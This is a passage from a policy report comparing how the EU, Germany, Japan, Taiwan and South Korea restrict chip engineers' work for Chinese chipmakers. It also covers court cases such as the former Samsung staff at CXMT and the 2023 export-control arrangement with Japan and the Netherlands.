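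Disclosing a trade secret is unlawful, and ASML's employees also sign confidentiality clauses. To use these protections, the owner of the information has to discover the disclosure, prove it and find a court that can enforce the judgment. In 2019 ASML won $845 million against a former engineer from China whom it accused of stealing trade secrets. The case did not concern his choice of employer. The defendant filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continues to operate in Beijing with Chinese government support. Reuters could not determine whether ASML or anyone else had taken legal action against the engineers in China's lithography programme.

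Transferring a controlled technology without a licence is an offence against the state, so the owner's consent makes no difference. Even ASML needs a licence to send its own EUV designs to China. An engineer who passes on controlled designs with the company's permission could therefore break export law without stealing anything. Stealing a company's secret customer list may not break export law, because the list may not be on any control list.

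### The European regulation on technical assistance

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), on which the Netherlands and Germany base their chip controls, has separate rules for exporting technology and for giving technical assistance, a distinction that matters when an engineer changes jobs.

An engineer in Eindhoven exports technology by emailing it to Shenzhen, making it available on a server there, or describing it over the telephone. Someone who carries listed documents in personal luggage is also an exporter. If the technology is on the common EU list, as EUV technology is, the engineer needs a licence whatever the recipient plans to do with it. As worded, however, the definition of an export does not cover an engineer who flies to Shenzhen and explains the same technology from memory.

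That engineer is giving technical assistance, which includes any technical support for development, manufacture, testing or repair, and the "transmission of working knowledge or skills". This definition covers much of an engineer's work but, unlike the general American definition of support, does not mention employment.

Article 8 requires a licence for technical assistance related to items on the EU list if the authorities have told the person that the items are or may be intended for one of these uses:

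- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo
- parts for military goods that someone exported without authorisation.

A person who already knows about such a use must report it and wait for a decision. Assistance is exempt if it passes on public information or basic research, or if it is the minimum needed to install, operate or repair a machine that has an export licence.

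EUV machines are on the list, so assistance with them meets the condition about items. The conditions about use are much harder to meet, because a laboratory that builds a lithography machine, or a plant that makes processors for phones and data centres, is not making nuclear weapons. But the wording "may be intended" is close to the American wording that work on advanced chips "could involve" support for such weapons. A European authority that accepted the American reasoning could try to apply it, but it would normally have to inform the engineer, which is difficult if it does not know the engineer has left.

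The military condition is narrow. It covers building an item into a product on a member state's military list, or using production equipment to develop, make or maintain such a product. A Chinese plant that made chips for a listed missile or radar could meet it, but general ties between the plant's owner and the army would not be enough.

It is also doubtful that China counts as a country under an arms embargo for this purpose. The regulation recognises embargoes based on a decision or common position of the Council, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe, or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. The EU's embargo on China dates from a declaration that the European Council, the meeting of heads of government, made in Madrid in June 1989 after that month's repression. *The Lifting of the EU Arms Embargo on China*, Grimmett's testimony to the US Senate,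 describes it as a rather brief political declaration. *China*, by the Belgian research institute GRIP, adds that member states have never agreed on its content and each interprets its scope for itself. Read literally, the regulation therefore seems to leave China out, though a national authority might read it more broadly.

Article 8 also applies by residence rather than nationality. It covers people who live in a member state, wherever they give the assistance, and people of any nationality who give it from EU territory. A retired Dutch engineer who lives in Veldhoven and spends a few months a year in Shenzhen is covered, but one who emigrates to China is not, even with a Dutch passport. An American who moves to China remains subject to section 744.6 unless they renounce their citizenship.

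### Dutch and German rules

The Netherlands adds little to the EU rules. According to Allen and Goldston, its Strategic Services Act of 2011 adopts the EU provisions on services. The Dutch chip rules are based on Article 9 of the EU regulation, which does not mention technical assistance. A Dutch engineer needs a licence to email controlled designs to China but generally not to accept a job there.

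Germany is closer to the American approach. The *Aussenwirtschaftsverordnung (AWV)* (2024), its foreign trade ordinance, requires a licence for some technical support in non-EU countries "by a German or a resident". This applies even to a German who settled in Shanghai ten years ago. The *Aussenwirtschaftsgesetz (AWG)* (2013), the statute behind the ordinance, defines technical support to include training, advice and passing on practical skills, even orally.

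The German triggers are nevertheless similar to the European ones. Section 49 of the ordinance covers weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them. Section 50 covers military end uses in countries under an arms embargo, as the EU regulation defines them, so the same doubt about China's status applies. The rules apply only if the licensing office, BAFA, has informed the person of the use, or if the person knows about it, in which case they must report it. Both sections exempt purely oral support unless it concerns technology on the German control lists. These provisions do not cover an ordinary job at a commercial chip plant.

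Sections 52a and 52b of the same ordinance also require a licence for technical support related to certain communications-surveillance equipment, again once BAFA has informed the German or resident concerned. The requirement depends on the kind of equipment and applies even without a weapons programme or arms embargo. Allen and Goldston say that allies control services only for weapons of mass destruction, which is slightly too narrow for Germany. The surveillance provisions show that a European government can restrict its citizens' work abroad on a technology that is not a weapon.

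Germany did not extend this model to chips when it added chipmaking equipment to its national control list in July 2024. The Bundesregierung's *Einundzwanzigste Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (2024) did not change the provisions on technical support. The new entries cover exports of technology that is essential for developing, producing or using certain listed goods, even if the buyer plans to use it for something unlisted. They exempt basic research and the minimum know-how needed to run or repair equipment that is unlisted or already licensed. The government expected the regulation to lead to a few dozen licence cases.

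The government might also need a wider power from parliament. German law lets it restrict what Germans do abroad in connection with certain goods, including their development and manufacture, but these are mainly weapons and goods for making them. A broader power covers other goods when there is a serious danger to a fundamental interest of society, but it does not extend in the same way to what Germans do abroad.

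### Japan's controls on technology

Japan regulates the transfer of knowledge mainly through Article 25 of its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Allen and Goldston write that the article requires a licence to export specific controlled technologies to a foreign country or a foreign person. The requirement depends on the technology, so it applies even if the purpose is not military. Japan's separate power over services does not apply here because Japan does not link chipmaking to weapons of mass destruction.

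Whether Japan's export controls cover a Japanese engineer's work at a Chinese chip plant depends on what he or she teaches. In September 2024 Japan began controlling technology for designing and making gate-all-around transistors, the newest type, in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. An engineer who hands over a recipe for such transistors would be transferring controlled technology. One who uses general experience to reduce defects on an older production line probably would not, even if the line is advanced enough to count under the American rule. Japan's controls are also much easier to apply to someone who sends files from Japan than to someone who has lived in China for years and works from memory.

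| Law | Applies to | Trigger | Ordinary job at a commercial advanced plant in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation, export of technology | Anyone sending or carrying it out of the EU | Technology on the EU list or a national list | Outside, unless the engineer sends or carries listed technology |
| EU regulation, Article 8, also applied by the Netherlands | Residents of member states; anyone assisting from EU territory | Weapons of mass destruction; military end use in an embargoed country; parts for illegally exported military goods | Outside |
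| German ordinance, sections 49 and 50 | Germans anywhere; residents | Weapons of mass destruction; military end use in an embargoed country | Outside |
| German ordinance, sections 52a and 52b | Germans anywhere; residents | Listed communications-surveillance equipment | Outside |
| Japanese act, Article 25 | Exporters of technology | Technology on the Japanese list | Outside, unless the engineer passes on listed technology |

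### The case for an allied rule on citizens' work

The main argument for such a rule is that lists of machines and documents do not cover know-how, the most useful thing an experienced engineer has. The Netherlands kept EUV machines out of China for years, but a team of former ASML staff then helped build a prototype there. A licence requirement would also let prosecutors act without proving that anyone stole a file. It might deter people who want to come home, draw a European pension or visit family, who may well include the retired engineers China recruited.

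Another argument is fairness, since an American employed by SMIC needs a licence for repairs that a Dutch colleague can do without one. Kevin Wolf, a former American export-control official quoted by Allen and Goldston, told the Senate in February 2023 that the allies would not control their citizens' activities, so Dutch and Japanese companies could still offer China services that American companies could not.

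However, copying the American rule would not have stopped the Shenzhen project, because the chip paragraph of section 744.6 does not cover ordinary employment or help in developing Chinese tools. Allies that wanted to prevent a similar case would need a broader rule, which would make the objections harder to answer.

### Objections

The first difficulty is the freedom to choose an occupation, which Article 15 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. The EU's dual-use regulation states that it respects the Charter. Japan's constitution also guarantees a similar freedom. Governments can limit these freedoms for a sufficient public reason, but a European court would probably ask whether the restriction goes further than it needs to. A ban on any job at SMIC would be harder to defend than a rule requiring engineers who worked on EUV optics to get a licence before doing the same work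 in China within a few years of leaving their jobs.

EU law limits what member states can do alone, because the EU regulation places technical assistance that involves a cross-border movement under the Union's powers. Article 8 lets a member state extend the controls to unlisted items and to cases where the person only has grounds for suspicion, but only for the uses already named. The Dutch parliament could cite Germany's surveillance provisions, though these date from 2015 or earlier, before the present regulation. It could also argue that someone who lives in China and works for a Chinese employer is not providing a service across a border. Neither argument is certain to succeed. Amending the regulation would be safer, but it would take years and require the agreement of many governments with no chip industry to protect.

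A rule would also mostly affect people of Chinese origin, as the American one does, because the engineers China recruits are often Chinese-born. Employers might respond by keeping Chinese-born staff away from sensitive work, including the many who do not intend to leave. Governments can reduce this effect by basing the rule on the work rather than the person's background, but they cannot remove it while China keeps recruiting many Chinese-born engineers.

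The strongest practical objection is that the rule would miss many of the people it is meant to cover. A Chinese citizen who leaves ASML and returns to China is neither a Dutch national nor a Dutch resident, so a rule based on citizenship or residence would not stop China from recruiting them. The two ASML employees who told Reuters about Huawei's approaches were Chinese nationals.

Governments could instead apply the duty to controlled technology that a person learned in Europe or Japan, regardless of the person's citizenship or current residence, much as American law does for technology acquired in the United States. This would close the gap in the European definition of an export, which omits in-person teaching abroad. It seems a better answer to the Shenzhen case than a rule on citizens, and it restricts fewer jobs. It would still be very hard to enforce against someone who stays in China,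 as ASML's experience with the $845 million judgment suggests.

### What governments have proposed

In December 2025 the Dutch Ministry of Defence told Reuters that the Netherlands was developing policies to make "knowledge institutions" screen personnel. The aim is to keep sensitive technology from people who have ill intentions or could be pressured. In 2023 the government considered a law to screen foreign doctoral students in technical fields. Both measures would control who gets access to knowledge, but neither would restrict an experienced engineer who leaves. The term "knowledge institutions" suggests universities and research institutes more than a company such as ASML.

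The Japanese government has been more explicit about the problem. Its 2022 National Security Strategy called for "measures against talent drain" alongside stronger export controls. In April 2024, a trade ministry report recommended a new framework for officials and companies to discuss technology transfers. Such discussions can help a company decide whether to share technology with a Chinese partner, but they give the ministry no power over a former employee who has accepted a job in China.

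## Taiwan and South Korea: limits on engineers hired by Chinese chipmakers

Taiwan and South Korea restrict their chip engineers more than Europe or Japan does. Courts in both have sent people to prison for taking chip secrets abroad, and Taiwanese investigators also raid offices where Chinese companies recruit. Both governments rely on laws about technology and relations with China rather than export controls, and neither has a general ban on its citizens working in Chinese chip plants.

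John Chen, a director of the Taiwanese chip designer MicroIP, told the news site Rest of World that Chinese companies often offered five times a Taiwanese salary, and that he later heard of offers of ten times as much. Edwards (2026) relays the site's findings in *166 Investigations, 36 Convictions*.

### Jobs and travel under Taiwan's Cross-Strait Act

Taiwan regulates its people's dealings with China through the Act Governing Relations between the People of the Taiwan Area and the Mainland Area, which lawyers call the Cross-Strait Act.

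Article 33 of the act bars Taiwanese from holding posts in China's political parties, armed forces or government, or in political organisations that Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council has listed. The fine is NT$100,000 to NT$500,000, or about $3,000 to $15,000 (Taipei Times, 2024). Commercial chipmakers normally fall outside these categories, so engineers can usually take jobs at them without asking the government.

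Since 28 April 2023, Article 9's travel restrictions have applied to some engineers. Under the current text, in 全國法規資料庫's *臺灣地區與大陸地區人民關係條例*, people need a permit to enter China if their work on a "national core key technology" is commissioned, subsidised or funded by the government above a certain level. They still need one for three years after the work or the funding ends. Agencies may extend that period for former officials who handled secrets, but the article does not let them extend it for engineers.

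The funding threshold keeps the rule narrow. Under *政府機關(構)委託補助出資國家核心關鍵技術計畫認定辦法*, the regulation that sets it, a project counts only if the government pays more than half of its research budget and its results fall on the official list of core technologies. A panel of at least five people from universities, industry and government decides whether a project qualifies. The organisation running the project then names the project leader and everyone on the team who knows the technical secrets.

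The funding agency sends these names to the National Immigration Agency, which passes them to the passport desks at every international airport and port, according to the agency's 2026 operating rules, *臺灣地區公務員及特定身分人員進入大陸地區作業規定*. According to an official guide, *從事涉及國家核心關鍵技術人員赴陸納管及造冊通知作業*, engineers are to apply at least seven working days ahead, with an invitation and an itinerary. They need a permit even to change planes in China. Accepted reasons for travel include visits to close relatives and professional exchanges. The fine for travelling without a permit is NT$2 million to NT$10 million, roughly $62,000 to $310,000.

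The rule's emphasis on public money fits the case that helped prompt it. Hestia Power, a silicon carbide chip designer whose investors included a state research institute, closed unexpectedly in February 2021. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, reports that key technology and staff moved to a similarly named company in Shanghai. Requiring travel permits for state-funded researchers might have slowed that move.

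The permit requirement does much less to restrict engineers at TSMC, which pays for most of its own research. A TSMC engineer who knows the company's newest process but has never worked on a mainly state-funded project can travel to Shanghai without a permit. Taipei Times (2021) reported that while the government was drafting the amendment, the Economic Democracy Union, a Taiwanese campaign group, argued that the proposal would not be enough to stop the theft of trade secrets and should cover more people, but the legislature kept the narrower version.

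### Theft of core key technologies

On 20 May 2022, Taiwan's legislature amended both the National Security Act and the Cross-Strait Act. Lee and Li's *Amendments to the National Security Act*, a law firm's summary, describes the new offence of acquiring, using, disclosing, copying or concealing a trade secret in a core key technology on behalf of a foreign country, China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile foreign force. The offence also covers doing so for an organisation that one of them controls, or with the intent to use the secret in one of these places.

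The maximum penalty is 12 years in prison and a fine of NT$100 million, about $3.1 million. If the offender earned more than that, the court can raise the fine to between two and ten times the profit. Attempts are also punishable, and an employer can be fined for offences its staff commit in the course of their jobs. Hsu, a commentator quoted by Resilience Media, said the old penalties were light enough to be worth risking, and that some engineers reckoned they could make a million dollars and serve only two years.

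The cabinet decides which technologies are on the list. It published the first 22 in December 2023, including chip production at 14 nanometres and advanced packaging (Taipei Times, 2023). The 14-nanometre entry is close to the American threshold for logic chips. The cabinet added ten technologies on 31 December 2024 and widened the list to 42 on 13 February 2026, according to Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026).

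Prosecutors have been slow to use the offence in cases involving China. The first investigations made public involved former TSMC employees whom officials suspected of working for companies from Japan and elsewhere. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced an engineer at Tokyo Electron to ten years for stealing TSMC's data, according to SoftwareSeni's *Why Taiwan Finally Cracked Down on Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China*. In July 2026, more than four years after the amendment, prosecutors brought the first indictment for taking a core technology to China, charging four former TSMC employees, as Chen (2026) reports in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*.

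The Tokyo Electron case helps show that the law is meant to protect Taiwan's lead over everyone, including allies, while the American rule on persons is meant to hold back China. The Taiwanese law also depends on whether the owner agrees, because a company that chooses to share its own secret has not had it stolen. TSMC, for example, makes 16-nanometre chips at a plant in Nanjing.

### The raids on hidden employers

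Chinese companies can hire engineers who stay in Taiwan. Many open an office in Hsinchu, the centre of the island's chip industry, and have the engineers send their designs to China electronically.

A Chinese company needs government approval to do business in Taiwan, including to hire people. Taiwanese law prohibits Chinese investment in chip design and requires a review for chip packaging, so many applicants would fail. Some companies instead register as being from another country or find a non-Chinese person to sign the papers. The 2022 amendments raised the maximum penalty for operating without approval to three years in prison and a fine of NT$15 million. People who lend their names to hidden Chinese investors face the same penalty.

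Edwards describes a 32-year-old chip designer in Hsinchu who joined Blue Ocean Smart System in 2020 for $120,000 a year, about double the industry average. The company presented itself as American, but he never spoke to an American colleague, and everyone who received his code and designs was in Nanjing. Investigators raided the office in August 2021, alleging that the company was a front for a Nanjing firm with almost the same Chinese name, and it closed.

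The Justice Ministry's Investigation Bureau, roughly Taiwan's FBI, has run a task force on such companies since 2020. It told Rest of World that over six years it had investigated 166 technology companies or groups for concealing Chinese ties. This is consistent with the 25 to 30 investigations a year that one of its investigators described to AFP in 2025 (GPS Daily, *Taiwan raids firms accused of stealing chip industry secrets*). Rest of World found court records for 36 of the cases. All 36 ended in convictions, and 33 involved research or chip design. The number of convictions is probably higher, because Taiwanese cases enter the public record only after a judgment.

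In March 2025 the bureau accused SMIC of recruiting engineers through an office in Hsinchu county, and said in a press release that SMIC had set up in Taiwan as a Samoan company. The raids that month covered 11 companies, according to *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity. The bureau investigated another 11 in March 2026. Between 13 July and 4 August 2026, 330 agents searched 64 locations and questioned 114 people about 17 more companies, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high-tech talent*. One was the Shanghai arm of ACM Research, a toolmaker that also appeared in the 2022 press reports on American executives at Chinese chip companies.

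Prosecutors favour cases of illegal Chinese business because they are easier to win than trade-secret cases. The Hsinchu prosecutors' office brings charges in about 70% of its illegal-business cases but only about 20% of its trade-secret cases. It is easy to establish whether a company has approval, whereas proving theft means showing what the engineer knew, where it came from and who received it.

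Vincent Huang, a lawyer for more than a dozen people whom the bureau summoned, said that some of them had no way to check who was really paying their employer. Hui He, who leads research on China's chip industry at the consultancy Omdia, rejects the idea that these offices are sinister, pointing out that Taiwanese and Western chip companies hire local engineers in China too. Unauthorised offices can go undetected for years. Prosecutors say that a software office for the phone maker OnePlus had been running without authorisation since 2014 and had recruited more than 70 engineers in Taiwan.

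Hui He, an analyst, has the impression that poaching has slowed in the past three to five years, partly because Taiwan and the United States have tightened their rules and partly because China now trains more of its own engineers. The bureau raided 100 companies in 2021, but it has not published enough to show whether later falls came from fewer offences or fewer raids.

### Liang Mong-song

The raids concern companies that recruit secretly in Taiwan, but Liang Mong-song went to SMIC openly, becoming its co-chief executive in October 2017. He had been a senior research manager at TSMC until 2009 and had joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued him over its trade secrets, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order barring him from working for Samsung until the end of that year.

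SMIC began making 14-nanometre chips in volume about two years later, and in 2022 analysts identified chips from its 7-nanometre process. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this progress was due to Liang, and SMIC also had a large research staff and foreign machines. But few people had his experience, which included leading research at two of the three chipmakers that were then most advanced.

The 2015 order named Samsung and had expired before he joined SMIC. The 2022 amendments came after his move and probably would not have stopped it. He would have needed a travel permit only if he had recently worked on a mainly state-funded project, and he had left TSMC eight years earlier. Article 33 would not have covered a commercial chipmaker. The National Security Act punishes the misuse of trade secrets, but the law leaves a manager free to use general skill and judgement, which can help a new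 employer a great deal.

By contrast, an American co-chief executive would need a licence to approve deliveries of foreign machines to SMIC's advanced plants, regardless of what he had learned at TSMC or when.

### Huawei and SMIC on Taiwan's export list

Taiwanese companies, as well as individual engineers, have helped build Chinese chip plants. On 3 October 2023 Bloomberg reported that Taiwanese technology firms were helping Huawei build plants in China. The Control Yuan, the state watchdog, opened an inquiry into whether Taiwan's rules had gaps. It noted in its report, *調査報告*, that much of Taiwan's chip technology originally came from the United States, and that Taiwan could face American retaliation if Washington thought it was helping China's technology to advance.

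On 14 June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list, according to TechInsights' *Taiwan's Export Controls on Huawei and SMIC* (2025). Taiwanese companies now need government permission to supply either one. This closed part of the gap with the American Entity List.

The penalties are weaker than the listing suggests. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act sets prison terms for exporting listed high-technology goods to restricted areas without a permit, but China counts as a restricted area only for 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts 10 for smuggling US military-grade chips to China*. An exporter who sends SMIC anything else without a permit probably risks administrative penalties, not prison. Breaking American export law is also not a crime in Taiwan. In the October 2026 case that the article describes, prosecutors instead charged people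 accused of sending American military-grade chips to China with fraud, forgery and money laundering.

In February 2026 Taiwan added 18 items, including advanced chipmaking equipment, to its export control list, according to the compliance company TIMEWELL. Taiwan's export law still does not control services, so the listing of SMIC does not stop a Taiwanese engineer from joining the company or repairing a machine in its plant.

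### South Korea's national core technologies

South Korea has protected industrial technology under a separate law, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, since 2007. The law lets the industry minister designate "national core technologies", which have high economic value or growth potential and could seriously harm national security or the economy if leaked abroad. The list contains more than 70 technologies, including the design and production of advanced memory chips.

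A company needs the ministry's approval to export a designated core technology that it developed with state research money. For other core technologies, it must notify the ministry, which can stop the transfer. Allen and Goldston, citing a Semiconductor Industry Association report, write that South Korea has used the act "on numerous occasions" to stop firms from transferring technology to China in cases unconnected to weapons.

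The act restrains individuals mainly through punishment. Leaking a national core technology abroad carries at least three years in prison. An amendment in force since July 2025 raised the maximum accompanying fine from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won, about $4.5 million. It also made convictions easier, because prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant knew the technology would be used abroad, whereas before they had to prove that this was the defendant's purpose.

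A second statute, on national high-tech strategic industries, took effect in August 2022. It covers a smaller group of technologies, including chips, and set a minimum of five years in prison for leaking them abroad. It also comes closer than any other South Korean law to controlling which jobs a person can take. A company that holds a strategic technology can have engineers designated as experts and sign contracts with them that limit moves to foreign competitors for a set time. If the company fears a leak, it can ask the ministry for records of an expert's travel in and out of the country.

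South Korea's government does not itself forbid engineers from working for Chinese chipmakers. A ban depends on the engineer signing a non-compete contract and the employer enforcing it in civil court. Judges sometimes order engineers to comply. In 2024, a Seoul court barred a former SK Hynix researcher from working for Micron, the American memory maker, and set a penalty of 10 million won for each day of violation. Such orders are much less useful against someone who has settled in the Chinese city of Hefei. The government can stop people from leaving the country during a criminal investigation, but it has no general permit system like Taiwan's for engineers with sensitive knowledge.

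### The former Samsung staff at CXMT

South Korea's best-documented case of engineers moving to a Chinese chipmaker involves former Samsung staff hired by ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker. The case concerned Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process. The United States later chose 18 nanometres as its first threshold for advanced DRAM.

In September 2016 a Samsung process engineer named Park copied process specifications by hand onto 12 pages of notes and smuggled them out, according to investigators cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*. The document was a recipe plan, which lists each production step and its settings. Controls on machines or computer files would not have stopped him from taking handwritten notes. Park is now the subject of an Interpol notice.

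Two other former Samsung employees, Kim and Jeon, joined CXMT in 2016. Kim headed its first phase of development, and Jeon oversaw investment in equipment. Jeon received about 2.9 billion won ($2.2 million) from the company over six years, including incentives and stock options. Prosecutors indicted Kim in January 2024 and Jeon in May 2025, more than seven years after Park made his notes.

In February 2025 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Kim under the industrial technology act and sentenced him to seven years in prison and a fine of 200 million won, about $139,000. An appeal court reduced the term to six years. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ordered a retrial, and its decision widened criminal liability for industrial espionage. On 23 April the High Court raised the sentence to six years and four months, with the same fine. The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year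 jail sentence in South Korea over China leak* reports that prosecutors had asked for 20 years.

The Seoul Central District Court sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison in April 2026. It ruled that the data was a national core technology, according to the Reuters report *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). In October the High Court cut the term to five years because he had not worked directly on developing the chips and had helped establish the facts in a related case.

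Jeon also testified that CXMT's then chief executive, David Wang, summoned Korean employees in late 2016 and demanded all the Samsung recipes and equipment information they had. According to Jeon's written statement, Wang threatened to report them to the South Korean government if they refused. This account should be treated with some caution because Jeon denied the charges throughout his first trial, admitted them only on appeal, and had a motive to present himself as a victim of pressure. Park's notes are stronger evidence that CXMT's Korean staff had Samsung's recipe.

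Yang, a former Samsung executive who led CXMT's second phase of development, is still on trial with former leaders of teams responsible for eight key production steps. In a case involving a smaller leak, the Seoul High Court upheld a shorter sentence of 18 months in August 2026 for a former SK Hynix employee who leaked secrets about image sensors while looking for jobs with Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon (Wang 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*).

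### Comparison with the American rule

An American doing Jeon's job today would need a licence to approve each foreign machine for an advanced line, even if they had taken no documents from a former employer. South Korea punished Jeon for using Samsung's recipe, not for doing the job itself.

The result is nearly the reverse for Kim's job. An American who led development at such a plant and stayed out of purchasing and repairs might need no licence under the chip paragraph of section 744.6, but South Korea gave Kim the longer of the two sentences.

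| Rule | Trigger | Before or after a leak | Enforced by | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American rule, section 744.6 | Citizenship or residence, together with the plant and the task | Before | Bureau of Industry and Security | Forecast of five licence applications a year for the main provision |
| Taiwan, travel permit | Knowledge from mainly state-funded work | Before | Interior ministry's review panel; Immigration Agency | Not known |
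| Taiwan, unapproved Chinese business | Ownership of the workplace in Taiwan | Before | Investigation Bureau; prosecutors | 166 investigations in six years; at least 36 convictions |
| Taiwan, National Security Act | Misuse of a listed trade secret | After, or on an attempt | Investigation Bureau; prosecutors | First China-linked indictment in July 2026 |
| South Korea, industrial technology act | Knowledge of a designated technology | Before for company exports; after for individuals | Industry ministry; police; prosecutors | 27 leaks abroad in 2024, 20 of them to China |
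| South Korea, contracts with named experts | Knowledge, and a signed contract | Before | Employer, through civil courts | Not known |

The case numbers measure different things. Taiwan's 166 investigations mostly concern Chinese offices on the island, where many of the engineers had never moved to China or stolen anything. Over the same six years, the Investigation Bureau closed 67 investigations into China-linked theft of technology secrets, which is a better match for the South Korean police figure, although that figure covers every industry. The American number is a forecast of paperwork and gives little indication of how many engineers changed jobs or stayed away.

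Rules that apply before a leak are easier to enforce when officials can use documents to check whether they apply. Officials can confirm a person's nationality, a plant's address or a missing business approval this way, but not what an engineer remembers. That is why the Hsinchu prosecutors drop most of their trade-secret cases and why the CXMT prosecutions came so late. But rules that rely on documents also catch people who have taken nothing, such as the designer at Blue Ocean Smart System, who lost his job, and Americans who only want to repair a machine.

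Neither Taiwan nor South Korea restricts that repair. A Taiwanese or South Korean engineer on an advanced Chinese plant's payroll can generally do it without a home-government licence, provided the engineer reveals no protected technology and does not need Taiwan's travel permit. South Korea's dispute with Washington over high-bandwidth memory concerns chip sales and does not affect this work. The gap with American rules on servicing is therefore about as wide for these two partners as it is for the Netherlands.

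## The 2023 arrangement with Japan and the Netherlands

In 2023, after months of talks with Washington, the Netherlands and Japan matched part of the American rules by requiring licences to export advanced chipmaking tools. Neither government named China as the reason. They did not match most of the other American controls, including those on engineers' work in Chinese plants.

### Why the United States acted first

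After consulting its main allies, the Biden administration published its October 2022 rules alone. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, written a few weeks after the three governments reached agreement, calls this a major diplomatic gamble and gives two reasons for it. Chinese chipmakers expected new controls and were buying tools as fast as they could, so any delay would have let them buy more. The administration also wanted to show that it was willing to bear the costs it was asking allies to bear.

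The American controls risked letting Dutch and Japanese firms take over the market. American companies were the only or dominant suppliers of several kinds of deposition, etching and inspection machine. Their Dutch and Japanese competitors had the skills to build substitutes but little reason to spend billions of dollars on research to win a small share of the market. With the Americans shut out of China, a substitute could capture a large market there and later compete elsewhere. CSIS thought China would need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. It gave no calculation for either estimate.

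Clete Willems, a trade lawyer, told a House committee in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese firms had made statements suggesting that the American rule would help their business in China, according to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*.

### The January 2023 understanding

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached their agreement in late January 2023 and published no text. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word for it than "deal", because the governments had yet to settle some details. The governments probably kept quiet to make Chinese retaliation less likely.

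CSIS inferred the arrangement's likely contents from the products each country makes and the aims of the American rule. Sources with knowledge of the talks confirmed two main points: the Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines, and they would stop their companies from supplying replacements for the tools that American firms could no longer sell. Restricting EUV machines was easy because the Dutch government was already refusing to license them, but immersion DUV machines mattered more because Chinese plants were still buying them.

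### The Dutch regulation

In a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the Netherlands would control exports of some DUV machines. She gave three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The government published the regulation on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September.

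The Dutch letter cited Articles 9 and 10 of the EU's dual-use regulation, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. Article 9 covers public security, and Article 10 helps other member states enforce a national listing. CSIS had expected the Dutch to use Article 4, which covers unlisted goods that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction. American officials had stressed the link between fast chips and Chinese nuclear weapons, and CSIS thought they did so partly to remind the Dutch that Article 4 was available.

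Controlling exports on public-security grounds suited the Dutch aims, which included technological leadership, a goal that has little to do with warheads. It also meant the government did not have to endorse the American weapons argument. Unless that argument is accepted, the EU rules on technical assistance do not cover an ordinary Chinese chip plant.

### Japan's 23 kinds of tool

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) proposed its controls on 31 March 2023, issued them on 23 May and brought them into force on 23 July. It amended the ministerial ordinance that specifies which goods and technologies are subject to licensing (Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2023). The ordinance implements the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which aims among other things to maintain "peace and security in Japan and in the international community", wording broad enough to cover chip tools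 without naming an adversary.

IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024) gives the number of items for each production step. The examples below come from *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for exporters by the compliance company TIMEWELL.

| Production step | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove impurities in a vacuum |
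| Deposition | 11 | Machines that lay down cobalt, tungsten, molybdenum or ruthenium, or build films one atomic layer at a time |
| Heat treatment | 1 | Machines that remove tiny voids from thin films |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion DUV machines; machines that apply and develop the coating for EUV; films that protect EUV masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern |
| Etching | 3 | Machines that cut three-dimensional structures or deep, narrow holes |
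| Inspection | 1 | Machines that check EUV masks |

The rules affected about ten Japanese companies. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that they were not a ban and not coordinated with the United States, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China*. His denial of coordination is hard to take literally because Japan and the Netherlands had agreed in principle to join the American controls two months earlier.

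An exporter needs a licence for any destination, but the procedure depends on the customer's country. Shipments to 42 countries and regions can go under bulk licences with simplified paperwork. Shipments to roughly 160 others, including China, need a separate licence for each transaction.

China objected to the Japanese and Dutch controls even though neither government had named it. The Chinese foreign minister told his Japanese counterpart that Japan "should not help a villain do evil", and the Chinese ambassador in The Hague warned that the Dutch move would have consequences. On 3 July 2023, after the Dutch rules were published but before the Japanese ones took effect, China announced licensing for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It did not present this as retaliation against either country.

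### What the arrangement left out

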